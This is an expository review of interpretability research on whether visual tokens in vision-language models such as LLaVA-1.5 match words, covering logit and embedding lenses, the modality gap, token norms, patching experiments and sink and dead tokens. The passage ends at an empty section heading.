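# Whether Visual Tokens Live in a Language Model's Vocabulary Space

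## How an image enters a language model, and three ways it could match words

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image and text and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. Many of these models contain a language model that was first trained on text alone. The language model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items, most of them words or pieces of words, and it represents each item as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. An image contains no vocabulary items, so the vision-language model converts it into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a word vector. These vectors are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them in the same layers as the words of the prompt.

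Since the same network processes visual tokens and words, visual tokens might in some sense be words too. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, have simple tools for turning a language model's internal vectors into readable vocabulary items. If the vector for a patch of fur decodes to "cat", researchers can use these tools to see easily what the model has extracted from each part of a picture. If visual tokens match words poorly, the tools can return nonsense, or plausible words that have little to do with what the network computes. The phrase "visual tokens live in vocabulary space" can mean at least three different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an image enters the model.

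### From pixels to an answer

Adapter-based models, a common design, join a vision encoder to a pretrained language model through a small trained network called the projector. Early-fusion models instead learn from images and text together from the start and have no pretrained language model as their base. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open adapter-based model that much of the later research examines.

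When LLaVA-1.5 is given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, its preprocessing code crops the image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. The vision encoder then computes one vector for each patch. This encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The encoder combines information from all the patches, so the vector for the cat's ear can also contain information about the sofa.

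The encoder's vectors have 1,024 entries, while those of Vicuna-7B, the language model in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, have 4,096. The projector converts the first kind of vector into the second. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix W, so a visual token was W times the encoder's vector for the patch. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which builds on the same model, lists the other components as a 24-layer encoder and a 32-layer language model.

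For text, a tokenizer splits the prompt into vocabulary items, and the model looks each one up in its input embedding matrix, a table with one row per item. "Cat" always enters as the same 4,096 numbers. The projector can put a visual token anywhere in the space, because it doesn't choose from a fixed list. The model then passes the 576 visual tokens and the word embeddings through its layers as one sequence.

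Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the model's vector at one position after a given layer. Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part transforms each position separately. So if the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image positions cannot depend on the question.

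After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by a second table, the unembedding matrix. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, write this step as W·LN(h), where h is the hidden state, LN is the normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary item a score, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next word. Some models, such as GPT-2, use one table for both input and output. Vicuna has separate tables, so a vector can be close to "cat" in one but not in the other.

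Although the encoder mixes information across patches, a visual token still mostly represents its own patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected visual tokens with an average token. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the cases where it had mentioned it before. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in 2%. They used simple pictures with one small instance of the object, so the figures are weaker evidence about crowded scenes. They still give some reason to expect a single visual token to represent what is at its position in the image.

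### Where the training loss falls

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection matrix, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They adjusted the matrix so that the language model would assign higher probability to the right caption, and compared this stage to training a "compatible visual tokenizer". In the second, they trained both the projection matrix and the language model on 158,000 samples of instructions and answers about images.

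Both stages minimise the same loss:

loss = − Σ log p(answer item | image, instruction, earlier answer items)

The sum covers only the assistant's answer and the marker that ends it, not the question or the image. A language model computes scores over the vocabulary at every position, including the cat's ear. But LLaVA's training never compares the scores at image positions with a target, so nothing directly teaches the model what to output there.

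Training shapes the visual tokens indirectly. The answer depends on the image through attention, and the loss pushes the projector towards vectors from which later positions can extract useful information. These vectors need not resemble any word. Neo and colleagues observed part of this attention route when they blocked attention from an object's tokens and their neighbours to the final position of the prompt. On a set of 100 questions about objects, performance fell to 82% of its normal level when they blocked it in the middle-to-late layers and to 67% when they blocked it in all layers.

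In ordinary text, a language model learns to predict the next word from the hidden state at each word, so we can expect an intermediate hidden state to decode into something sensible. At the word "black", that might be "cat". An image patch has no agreed next word. When the hidden state at the cat's ear decodes to "cat", the word names what the patch shows, although the training objective didn't require this.

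### Two ways to read a vector as a word

The logit lens applies the model's own output step too early. It takes a hidden state h from an intermediate layer, normalises it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. With u(w) for the unembedding vector of vocabulary item w:

logit lens score of w = Norm(h) · u(w)

The final hidden state equals h plus everything that the remaining layers add. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the logit lens as setting those additions to zero. The lens works to the extent that the later layers refine a guess already present in h.

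The embedding lens compares h with the input table. With e(w) for the input embedding of w, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

embedding lens score of w = h · e(w) / (‖h‖ ‖e(w)‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the norm, or length, of the vector h. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LATENTLENS* that both tools score every item in a list against the hidden state and offer the few highest-scoring items as the description. The tools differ in their list of reference vectors and their measure of similarity.

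The choice of measure alone can change the answer. Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, three vocabulary items, and one table for both input and output, and that its hidden state at some position is (4, 1). We ignore normalisation for now.

| Item | Vector | Inner product with (4, 1) | Cosine similarity with (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.97 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
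| the | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.86 |

Cosine similarity picks "cat" because (4, 1) points almost along the cat axis. The inner product picks "the", which has a longer vector. An inner product equals the cosine multiplied by both norms, so longer vectors have an advantage that cosine similarity removes.

Multiplying the hidden state by 40 gives (160, 40). The inner products become 160, 40 and 200, and the cosines don't change, so both rankings stay the same. Visual tokens can be far longer than word embeddings, and their length affects other things in the network, but it cannot by itself explain why one of these lenses returns the wrong word.

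The model's final normalisation usually gets too little attention, but a logit lens without it can rank words differently. Belrose and colleagues include it in their formula for the lens, while Neo and colleagues and Krojer and colleagues describe the lens as multiplication by the unembedding matrix. In Vicuna, the normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which would cancel the factor of 40, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which can reorder the scores. GPT-2's version first subtracts the mean of the entries. In the toy example, it turns (4, 1) into (1, −1), and "cat" then beats "the" by 1 to 0. Having only two dimensions exaggerates the effect.

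Both lenses also have the weakness that they return a result for any vector, even one made of random numbers. A list of top items is therefore evidence only when combined with an independent check, such as whether the item matches the label a human annotator gave the object.

The logit lens has a mixed record even on text. Belrose and colleagues found that on one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and that at most layers it systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others. In more than half the layers of two other models, its top prediction was often the input word rather than a plausible next word. So when the lens gives a nonsensical result for a visual token at layer 10, the cause may be a limitation of the lens.

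### Three claims and the modality gap

The most literal reading of "visual tokens live in vocabulary space" is that they lie near input embeddings. The projector would then turn a picture of a cat into roughly the vector with which the word "cat" enters the model, and the embedding lens is the obvious way to test this. The training loss does not require such a match, though the idea is attractive because the projector's output enters the model at the same place as word embeddings. The test also needs a threshold for "near", because "cat" can be the closest item in the vocabulary to a visual token with a cosine similarity of only 0.05.

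A different claim is that the unembedding matrix decodes visual tokens into words. This claim concerns the output side, and it can hold at one layer and fail at another. A visual token could enter the language model unlike any word and decode as "cat" after twenty layers of processing.

Third, visual tokens may resemble words in context. A word's hidden state soon differs from its vocabulary entry because attention mixes in information from the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". Hidden states of words in real sentences therefore provide a third set of reference vectors, which neither table contains. A visual token could match no word under either vocabulary lens and still be close to the hidden state of "bank" in a sentence about a river.

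Evidence for or against one of these claims is not automatically evidence for or against the others. Image vectors and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions of a space they supposedly share, which may seem to refute all three claims but does not automatically do so. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* and measured it as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. In CLIP, where all vectors have norm 1, the distance between the two averages was 0.82. They traced the gap to the tendency of any one network's outputs to fall within a narrow cone of directions, even before training. Networks with different random starting weights produce different cones, and CLIP's training objective keeps them apart.

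Shukor and Cord found a separation comparable to CLIP's inside frozen language models, including Vicuna-7B. Visual tokens resembled each other, and words resembled each other, much more than visual tokens resembled words. They concluded that the models do not completely translate image vectors into text vectors. However, the similarity between image and text vectors rose through the layers, most of all in the middle ones.

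Why a gap need not prevent decoding is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose every visual token is a word-like vector h plus one constant offset g. Then the score of item w is

(h + g) · u(w) = h · u(w) + g · u(w)

If g is orthogonal to all the vocabulary vectors, the last term is zero for every item and the ranking does not change. In the toy example, we can add a third coordinate to every vector, zero for the three words and 100 for the hidden state, which becomes (4, 1, 100). The inner products are still 4, 1 and 5. The cosines fall to 0.040 for "cat", 0.010 for "dog" and 0.035 for "the", so the hidden state is now nearly orthogonal to every word, but "cat" still has the highest cosine. The correct item can therefore rank first even when the hidden state has low similarity to the vocabulary as a whole.

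An offset in another direction can cause a wrong match. Adding (0, 10) to the original hidden state gives (4, 11), for which "dog" has the highest cosine similarity. If every visual token carried that offset, many patches would move closer to "dog" regardless of what they showed.

Work on CLIP-like models suggests that the harmless case is realistic for those models. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) contains a proof that when the same orthogonal gap separates every image from its caption, a linear model fitted to one modality transfers to the other with no loss of accuracy. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, showed that CLIP-style training produces such a gap under certain conditions. They also shrank the gap in existing models by moving one modality towards the mean of the other, without reducing accuracy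 on clean inputs. However, Liang and colleagues had found that changing the size of CLIP's gap can change the model's accuracy, so the gap is probably not exactly orthogonal in practice. These results do not establish whether the gap is harmless for visual tokens inside a language model. Testing that would require measuring the gap's direction relative to the vocabulary vectors, since its size is not very informative there.

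### Early readings of image vectors

Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) made one of the first attempts to read image vectors as words. Their captioning system, *ClipCap*, uses a mapping network to turn CLIP's single vector for a whole image into a short series of vectors, called a prefix, which it feeds to GPT-2. They looked up the vocabulary item closest to each prefix vector by cosine similarity. When they had trained GPT-2 along with the mapping network, the list included words that fitted the picture, such as "motorcycle". When they had kept GPT-2 frozen, the list was "essentially unreadable", and many of the prefix vectors were the same from one image to the next. They attribute this to the mapping network also having to steer a language model that cannot adapt. The comparison rests on a handful of example images, and the two versions also used different mapping networks. Yet the version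 with the unreadable prefix scored slightly higher on the COCO captioning benchmark, so the language model evidently did not need readable input. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) then showed that a single linear map can connect an image encoder to a language model. They froze both the encoder and the language model GPT-J and trained only the map, on captions. With CLIP as the encoder, the captions scored 54.9 on COCO's usual measure, against 47.5 for a comparison system that also tuned the encoder and added trainable parts to the language model. With BEIT, an encoder trained without any language, the score was 22.3, still far above the 5 or so from untrained encoders. BEIT's captions named the right animal only 13% of the time, against 59% for CLIP, but the wrong animals tended to be similar ones. A linear map can only rotate, stretch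 and flatten, so the two networks must already have organised some of their content in similar ways. Merullo and colleagues nonetheless described the projected vectors as soft prompts, inputs that correspond to no discrete word.

That left open what happens after the visual tokens enter. Neo and colleagues assumed that the projector's outputs have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, and applied the logit lens to the later layers of LLaVA-1.5. There, visual tokens increasingly decoded to items that described their own patch. In 170 COCO images with a large object, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had its class name as their top item in the best layer for that image. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, the share of patches was 6.5%. Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these percentages,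 while requiring the exact class name lowers them, because the lens often returned something more specific, such as the fragments "swe" for a sweater and "diam" for its diamond pattern. Some background patches decoded to numbers that might have been counts of objects. These numbers remained after Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens concerned, which suggests they came from the language model rather than the image. Neo and colleagues called it surprising that the lens worked at all, given that LLaVA has no next-word training on images. Later work has tested the finding with more models and other reference vectors. Krojer and colleagues found that the share of visual tokens with a fitting description more than doubled when they compared the tokens with words in context instead of with either vocabulary table.

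## Why projected visual tokens are longer than word embeddings, and what follows

A visual token's norm is usually several times that of a word embedding, and in some models more than thirty times. As the rescaling example above showed, this difference alone cannot change which word a lens returns. It may still matter, because a language model builds each hidden state by adding an update to the previous one, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A visual token that doesn't resemble any word when it enters the language model could therefore stay that way for many layers.

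### How long visual tokens are

*The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured average norms in four adapter-based models, using 1,000 samples from visual question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Visual tokens before the projector | Visual tokens after the projector | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 | 39.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 | 56.88 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 137.93 | 4.78 | 0.85 |
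| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 | 4.58 | 0.80 |

Token norms vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation after the projector is 45.58, which exceeds the mean, so a minority of very long tokens must be raising the average. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported in *Beyond Semantics* that visual norms ranged from about 10 to 1,000 on 5,000 COCO images, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text.

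The vectors already have much of their length when they leave the vision encoder. CLIP's outputs have an average norm of 29.30, and those of SigLIP, a newer encoder, average 71.78. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Pre-Norm design, which most current encoders and language models share. A Pre-Norm network normalises a vector before each attention or feed-forward step, but adds the step's output to the vector as it was before normalisation. The vector therefore tends to get longer with every layer, and word embeddings have not yet been through any layers.

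The projector could undo the difference, but the training loss has no term for length. The projector makes the vectors somewhat longer in LLaVA-1.5 and shortens them by very different factors in the other three models. Those three projectors contain normalisation layers. Li and colleagues conclude that having such a layer inside the projector doesn't guarantee that the lengths match, because the weights around it can set almost any final scale.

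Li and colleagues also found that the average norm of the word embeddings rose from 0.80 in Qwen2.5 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL, and that the markers that open and close an image became some of the longest vectors in the table, with norms of 1.40 and 2.15. They interpret this as the model compensating for long visual tokens. But the average fell slightly between Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, from 0.69 to 0.68, so any compensation is neither large nor general.

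A vector can be long because all of its entries are large or because a few are enormous. The second case would be a problem for any lens that uses cosine similarity, since those few entries would determine every comparison. Krojer and colleagues checked this in nine models they had built by training projectors for frozen language models. They plotted the entries of the longest visual token in each model. The entries followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across all 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so the excess length was spread over the whole vector. This evidence comes from one extreme token per model, and that token occurred at the input only in the models based on Llama 3. In the others it occurred at layer 24.

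The scale varies widely with the language model. In the same measurements, the longest visual tokens had norms of about 1,000 with OLMo-7B, while some exceeded 100,000 with Llama 3 and Qwen2.

### Why a longer vector turns more slowly

In a Pre-Norm language model, the attention and feed-forward steps receive a normalised copy of the hidden state. Multiplying the hidden state by 40 does not change that copy, so the update stays the same size, but the model adds it to a vector that is 40 times longer.

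Let C be the length of the update and φ the angle between the update and the hidden state. The update has a part of length C cos φ along the hidden state, which only changes its norm, and a part of length C sin φ at right angles to it, which turns it. The angle of the turn then follows from the right-angled triangle that these parts form:

tan(angle) = C sin φ / (norm + C cos φ)

If C = 1 and φ = 90 degrees, the whole update goes into turning the vector, and the formula reduces to 1/norm. In LLaVA-1.5, a word embedding with the average norm of 1.08 would turn by about 43 degrees, and a visual token with the average norm of 39.96 would turn by 1.4 degrees. In KimiVL, the visual token would turn by 12 degrees.

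The difference accumulates over many layers. Suppose that 32 layers each add an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The LLaVA word vector ends with a cosine similarity of 0.19 to its starting direction, and the visual token ends with 0.99. The word vector's norm also grows to 5.8, so the last layer turns it by only 10 degrees. Text therefore changes direction fastest at the start, while the visual token turns by about 1.4 degrees at each layer.

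For these figures, Li and colleagues assume that within a layer the update has the same length for every token and makes the same expected angle with the hidden state. Normalisation makes the update's length independent of the hidden state's norm, but the update still depends on the hidden state's direction, which differs between images and text. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, measured the updates and found that their lengths often differ between images and text. In PaliGemma-3B, an adapter-based model from Google with an 18-layer language model, layer 7 changed text vectors drastically and visual tokens hardly at all. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average update to text in one early layer was about 130 long, again with no matching change in the visual tokens. One or two extreme tokens could dominate such averages. Still, if layers add larger updates to text than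 to images, visual tokens would change slowly even if they had the same norm as words.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that unequal turning rates drive matching image and text vectors apart. They model the turns as random, in which case the expected cosine between a visual token and a word shrinks at each layer by the factor

cos(angle for the visual token) × cos(angle for the word)

They prove that this factor is highest when the two angles are equal, provided that the product of their tangents stays fixed. That condition undermines the argument, because it requires the word to turn more slowly when the visual token turns faster, and shortening the visual token does not slow the word. With the LLaVA numbers above, the factor is 0.73 at the measured norms and 0.54 if the visual token also has a norm of 1.08, so on this model matching the norms would separate the vectors sooner. Random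 turns also describe a trained network poorly, since its updates can move a visual token towards something useful. The formula for a single turn still holds, but it does not establish that the mismatch must damage alignment.

To test this directly, Li and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the one a layer earlier. Visual tokens changed less than text tokens in the four models, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where the norms differ most, than in the Kimi and GLM models. The formula predicts this pattern, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish the cause.

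Ovis 2.5 seemed to be an exception. It represents patches through a learned table of visual vocabulary items, and Li and colleagues report an average norm of 64.00 for that table, against 1.38 for text. Yet its visual tokens and words changed at similar rates. Li and colleagues suggest that a visual vocabulary may prevent the slowdown. Another possible explanation is that the table they measured held values at or near its random starting point. They report a mean norm of 64.00 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which exactly match those of vectors of 4,096 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. If the table was near its starting point, the norm of 64 is weak evidence about the vectors that the language model receives in practice.

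### What slow turning does to a readout

A visual token's length can harm early decoding only indirectly, by slowing changes in the token's direction. In the example with C = 1, a LLaVA visual token that had to turn 60 degrees to resemble the right word would need more than 40 layers even if every update pushed it the right way, but the language model has only 32.

However, a token doesn't always have to turn far to decode to a different word. In the toy example of the modality gap, the hidden state (4, 1, 100) was closest to "cat". If a layer adds (−4, 4, 0), the state becomes (0, 5, 100), which is closest to "dog". The vector has turned by only 3 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.998. So a visual token can look almost static from layer to layer while the word it decodes to changes. Slow turning hinders decoding mainly when the large, slowly changing part of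 the vector itself favours the wrong words.

### How much visual tokens change in practice

With frozen language models, visual tokens keep their direction through many layers. Krojer and colleagues compared each hidden state with the vector that entered the model at the same position. The cosine similarity often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for visual tokens, but often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text. They attribute the difference to the encoder and projector, which have already given the image the kind of processing that the early layers give words. The measurement fits both this explanation and the competing one based on norms.

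Visual tokens are less stable when developers also train the language model on images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model and encoder were both trainable during some stages, Krojer and colleagues found that the similarity of visual tokens to their input fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers, which means the final vectors were almost at right angles to the starting ones. For text tokens, the similarity started at 0.15 and stayed low.

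Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained an encoder, a projector and a small Qwen2.5 language model together. They tracked changes with centred kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of vectors and ignores any scaling or rotation the vectors share. On questions about charts, visual tokens changed smoothly through the network, with the largest changes in the later layers, while text changed most in the early ones. Because the measure ignores shared rotations, it cannot test the turning formula. It does show that the relations among visual tokens also change, so the language model does more than pass them along unaltered.

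Shanbhag and colleagues tested how much the changes matter to the output using activation patching, which replaces a hidden state during a run with one recorded elsewhere. They gave PaliGemma-3B images and asked how many objects were present, then replaced the hidden states in layers 15 to 17 with those recorded from layers 2 to 4. They measured how far the next-word probabilities moved from those of a normal run using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The mean divergence was 0.20 when they patched the visual tokens and 34.23 when they patched the text. The corresponding figures were 0.01 and 11.36 for Qwen2-VL-2B, and 0.28 and about 40.9 for PaliGemma2-10B. They conclude that visual representations undergo little to no transformation.

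The contrast between the text and visual patches is less informative than it looks. The text patch covered every text position, including the last one, from which the model computes its answer. Overwriting that position near the end of the network discards nearly all the computation behind the answer, so a very large divergence is unsurprising. For the visual patch, later positions may already contain the image information they need by layers 15 to 17 of an 18-layer model. Changing the visual tokens would then have little effect, however much they had developed. Shanbhag and colleagues' other result supports this possibility: when they moved early visual states into the middle layers instead, the mean divergence rose to 0.89. If the divergence arose only because the tokens had changed since layer 4, it should have been smaller in the middle layers, where the tokens had had fewer layers in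 which to change.

A second reason for doubt is that visual tokens in the 7B version of Qwen2-VL end up nearly at right angles to their input, while in the 2B version, early visual states can replace late ones with almost no effect. The two sizes may differ, but together the results suggest that late visual states can change a great deal without the answer depending on those changes. The patching test is therefore better evidence of when the model uses the image than of how far the visual tokens have moved.

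In another experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues chose eight words from each image's caption, found the visual token closest to each word by cosine similarity at the input, and replaced that token with the word's embedding. Attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers. They infer that word embeddings arrive with less meaning than visual tokens and need more processing. They also argue that the replacement preserved the meaning, but the visual token nearest to a word may be a poor match for it, and the swap changed both the vector's direction and its norm. Inserting unrelated words, or word embeddings scaled to the norm of a visual token, would help separate these causes. The studies of PaliGemma-3B and its relatives used only 100 to 200 samples for most analyses, and 82 for one of the patching tests on the 10B model, and the questions varied little in type.

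### Is the extra length a defect?

Li and colleagues regard the mismatch as a defect and propose to remove it by adding a LayerNorm directly after the projector. This normalisation layer standardises each visual token, then multiplies its entries by trainable gains. Standardising a vector with D entries gives it a norm of about √D, so a starting gain of T/√D brings the norm to about T, which they set to the average norm of the word embeddings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the starting gain is about 0.013.

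Such a small gain makes training harder because the LayerNorm also multiplies the gradients passing back to the projector and encoder by the gain, shrinking them by a factor of about 75. Li and colleagues therefore divide these gradients by the average gain. This restores them to normal size while leaving the visual tokens short in the forward pass.

They trained models with the LLaVA-1.5 design and a SigLIP encoder from the start, with and without the two changes:

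| Language model | Version | MMBench | MM-Star | POPE | SEED-Bench-2 | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No added layer | 71.39 | 37.72 | 88.14 | 42.86 | 40.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LayerNorm | 72.16 | 41.19 | 88.88 | 47.26 | 45.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LayerNorm and gradient correction | 71.82 | 41.24 | 88.26 | 45.56 | 44.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No added layer | 76.80 | 50.34 | 87.51 | 56.65 | 47.00 |
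| Qwen2.5-7B | LayerNorm | 75.60 | 48.08 | 87.83 | 59.51 | 47.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LayerNorm and gradient correction | 77.66 | 50.58 | 87.87 | 58.27 | 49.40 |

The Llama model gained an average of 2.9 points across these five benchmarks from the LayerNorm alone and 2.0 with the correction. The Qwen model gained almost nothing from the LayerNorm alone and 1.1 points with the correction. Li and colleagues used one random seed, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the gains of 3 to 5 points on three of the Llama benchmarks are less likely to be noise.

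Faster turning is only one possible cause of these gains. The Llama model improved most on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that contains no images, where its score rose from 45.19 to 53.21 with the LayerNorm alone. Since the test has no visual tokens for the new layer to process, the improvement must come from the language model's trained weights. Perhaps short visual tokens disturbed the model's existing abilities less during training, which may also explain some of the gains on image questions.

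Qi and colleagues had tried a similar remedy, normalising the encoder's outputs to match the norms of text, and reported better spatial reasoning. They argued that long visual tokens overwhelm the signal that marks each token's position. They had found that randomly shuffling LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens lowered its scores on four benchmarks by between 0.2 and 2.74 points, which suggests that the model makes little use of their order. Li and colleagues object that a Pre-Norm model normalises hidden states before it computes attention and applies the position signal, so the long vectors never reach that step. The objection is sound, so the shuffling result needs another explanation. One possibility is that the benchmarks rarely require the model to know where things are.

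In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of length. They multiplied the visual tokens of a trained model by 0.01 before passing them to the language model. The early layers then changed the visual tokens about as much as they change text, as the turning formula predicts, but the model understood images less well. Fan and colleagues infer that the projector learns to make visual tokens long because this lets them pass through the early layers without unnecessary changes and reach the middle layers, whose text vectors they resemble more closely.

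An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports part of this view. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered further up. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 with entry at layer 5 and 51.3 with entry at layer 10. A retrained model can evidently do without most of what the first few layers do for images. The idea that projectors lengthen visual tokens for this purpose is less convincing. Of the four projectors that Li and colleagues measured, only LLaVA's makes vectors longer, and most of the length is already present in the encoder's output.

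Rescaling a trained model and retraining with a new scale are different tests, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The layers of a trained model have adapted to visual tokens of a certain length. If the tokens are shortened afterwards, the early layers make large updates to them that training never had a chance to make useful, so we should expect performance to drop whichever length is better to train with. Multiplying by 0.01 also makes the tokens much shorter than word embeddings. In LLaVA-1.5 it would reduce the average visual token's length from 39.96 to 0.40, compared with 1.08 for a word. The rescaling experiment shows that a trained model depends on the length of its visual tokens. Li and colleagues show that a model trained with shorter tokens can do at least as well, but not that the tokens can be shortened after training without harm.

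One detail of the LayerNorm experiments suggests that the best length may lie between the two extremes. After the first training stage, the average gain in a Llama model had risen from about 0.02 to 0.04, roughly doubling the length of the visual tokens. In a comparison model whose gains started at the usual value of 1, the average had fallen to 0.96. Li and colleagues say that training failed to get started in the second model, but the gains moved by similar absolute amounts in both. The starting value matters so much because a change of 0.02 doubles a gain of 0.02 but barely affects a gain of 1. Li and colleagues also note that identical rates of change for images and text may not be optimal. Training otherwise identical models at five or six fixed lengths, from that of a word to that of a LLaVA visual token, would test whether an intermediate length is best more directly than either experiment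 has.

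## Looking up visual tokens in the input vocabulary

The embedding lens ignores the vector length of visual tokens, so it can test the most literal version of the vocabulary claim whether those vectors are long or short. Fan and colleagues applied the lens to the projector's output, which Neo and colleagues had assumed to be meaningless in the vocabulary. For some visual tokens, the lens returns the name of what they show, and for many it returns fragments of words. About 40% of the tokens hardly differ from one photograph to the next.

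Any match the lens finds at the input must come from the encoder and projector, because the language model has not yet acted on the vector. When a visual token decodes to "cat" at layer 25, the word may instead have come from the language model's own layers. Because the table of input embeddings stays fixed, running the same lens after each layer gives an idea of what the language model adds. However, the lens can only detect additions that bring a token closer to some row of the table. Even words move away from their input embeddings within a few layers, so a visual token could gain a lot of content later on without the lens detecting it.

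### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Fan and colleagues took 10,000 COCO images and grouped the projected visual tokens within each one. They chose a token as an anchor, put every token with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to it in the same cluster, and compared the clusters' average vectors across images. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 gave much the same clusters. They sorted the tokens as follows.

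| Group | Approximate share | How Fan and colleagues identify it | What the embedding lens returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-encoder sinks | 10% together with the next group | Norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer | "igh" |
| Language-model sinks | See above | Extreme values in two particular entries of the hidden state | "jav" |
| Dead tokens | 30% | Largest cluster, far from the word embeddings and nearly the same in every image | Punctuation and parts of syllables |
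| Alive tokens | 60% | Everything left over | Often several words that fit the patch |

An attention sink is a position that attracts a lot of attention but contributes little to the output. In text, the marker that opens the sequence is often one. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are also sinks, mostly in the background of the picture, and that they have very large values in the same two entries as the opening marker (1,415 and 2,533). They count a token as a sink if the larger of these two values is at least 20 times the root mean square of all the entries. Fan and colleagues adopted this test for the language-model sinks. These tokens start to act as sinks only after layer 2, but their average vectors already have a similarity above 0.95 across images when they enter the model, and the similarity is above 0.99 for the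 vision-encoder sinks.

"Igh" and "jav" are the table rows nearest to the average vectors of the two kinds of sink. They are the same whatever the photograph shows, so they label a cluster and don't describe the image.

Dead tokens seem to originate in the encoder. Their norms rise sharply around layer 21 of CLIP's 24, where the tokens also settle on a common direction. Inside the language model they change less than other visual tokens, and together they receive under 8% of the attention from text positions to the image. Tokens are classed as "alive" only by elimination, when they are neither sinks nor dead, although Fan and colleagues also report that these tokens cluster around the centre of the word embeddings in a two-dimensional plot.

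### What removing each group does

If sinks and dead tokens carry no useful information, deleting them before they reach the language model should not hurt performance. Fan and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each score below is an average over several benchmarks in one category. Localisation means finding the image region that a phrase describes.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Localisation | Hallucination | Average |
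|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The difference between 53.7 and 50.1 is good evidence that the clustering separates tokens of unequal value, but weaker evidence that dead tokens are empty. Nearly all of the one-point gain comes from localisation, where Fan and colleagues report improvements of 3.4 to 4.0 points on each of the three test sets. Dead tokens were therefore lowering the model's localisation scores, which they could not do if they were inert, as Fan and colleagues describe them. They probably interfere with how the model finds positions.

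Randomly removing 30 per cent of the 576 visual tokens, about 173 or half the number of alive tokens, lowered scores on general questions by only 1.5 points. Many visual tokens are therefore dispensable, including ones that carry content, because neighbouring patches repeat much of the same information.

Kang and colleagues had obtained a similar result for language-model sinks. Blocking text positions from attending to these sinks barely changed performance, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. When Fan and colleagues removed the sinks, the attention that had gone to them shifted to sinks in the prompt's text.

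### Two figures for object labels

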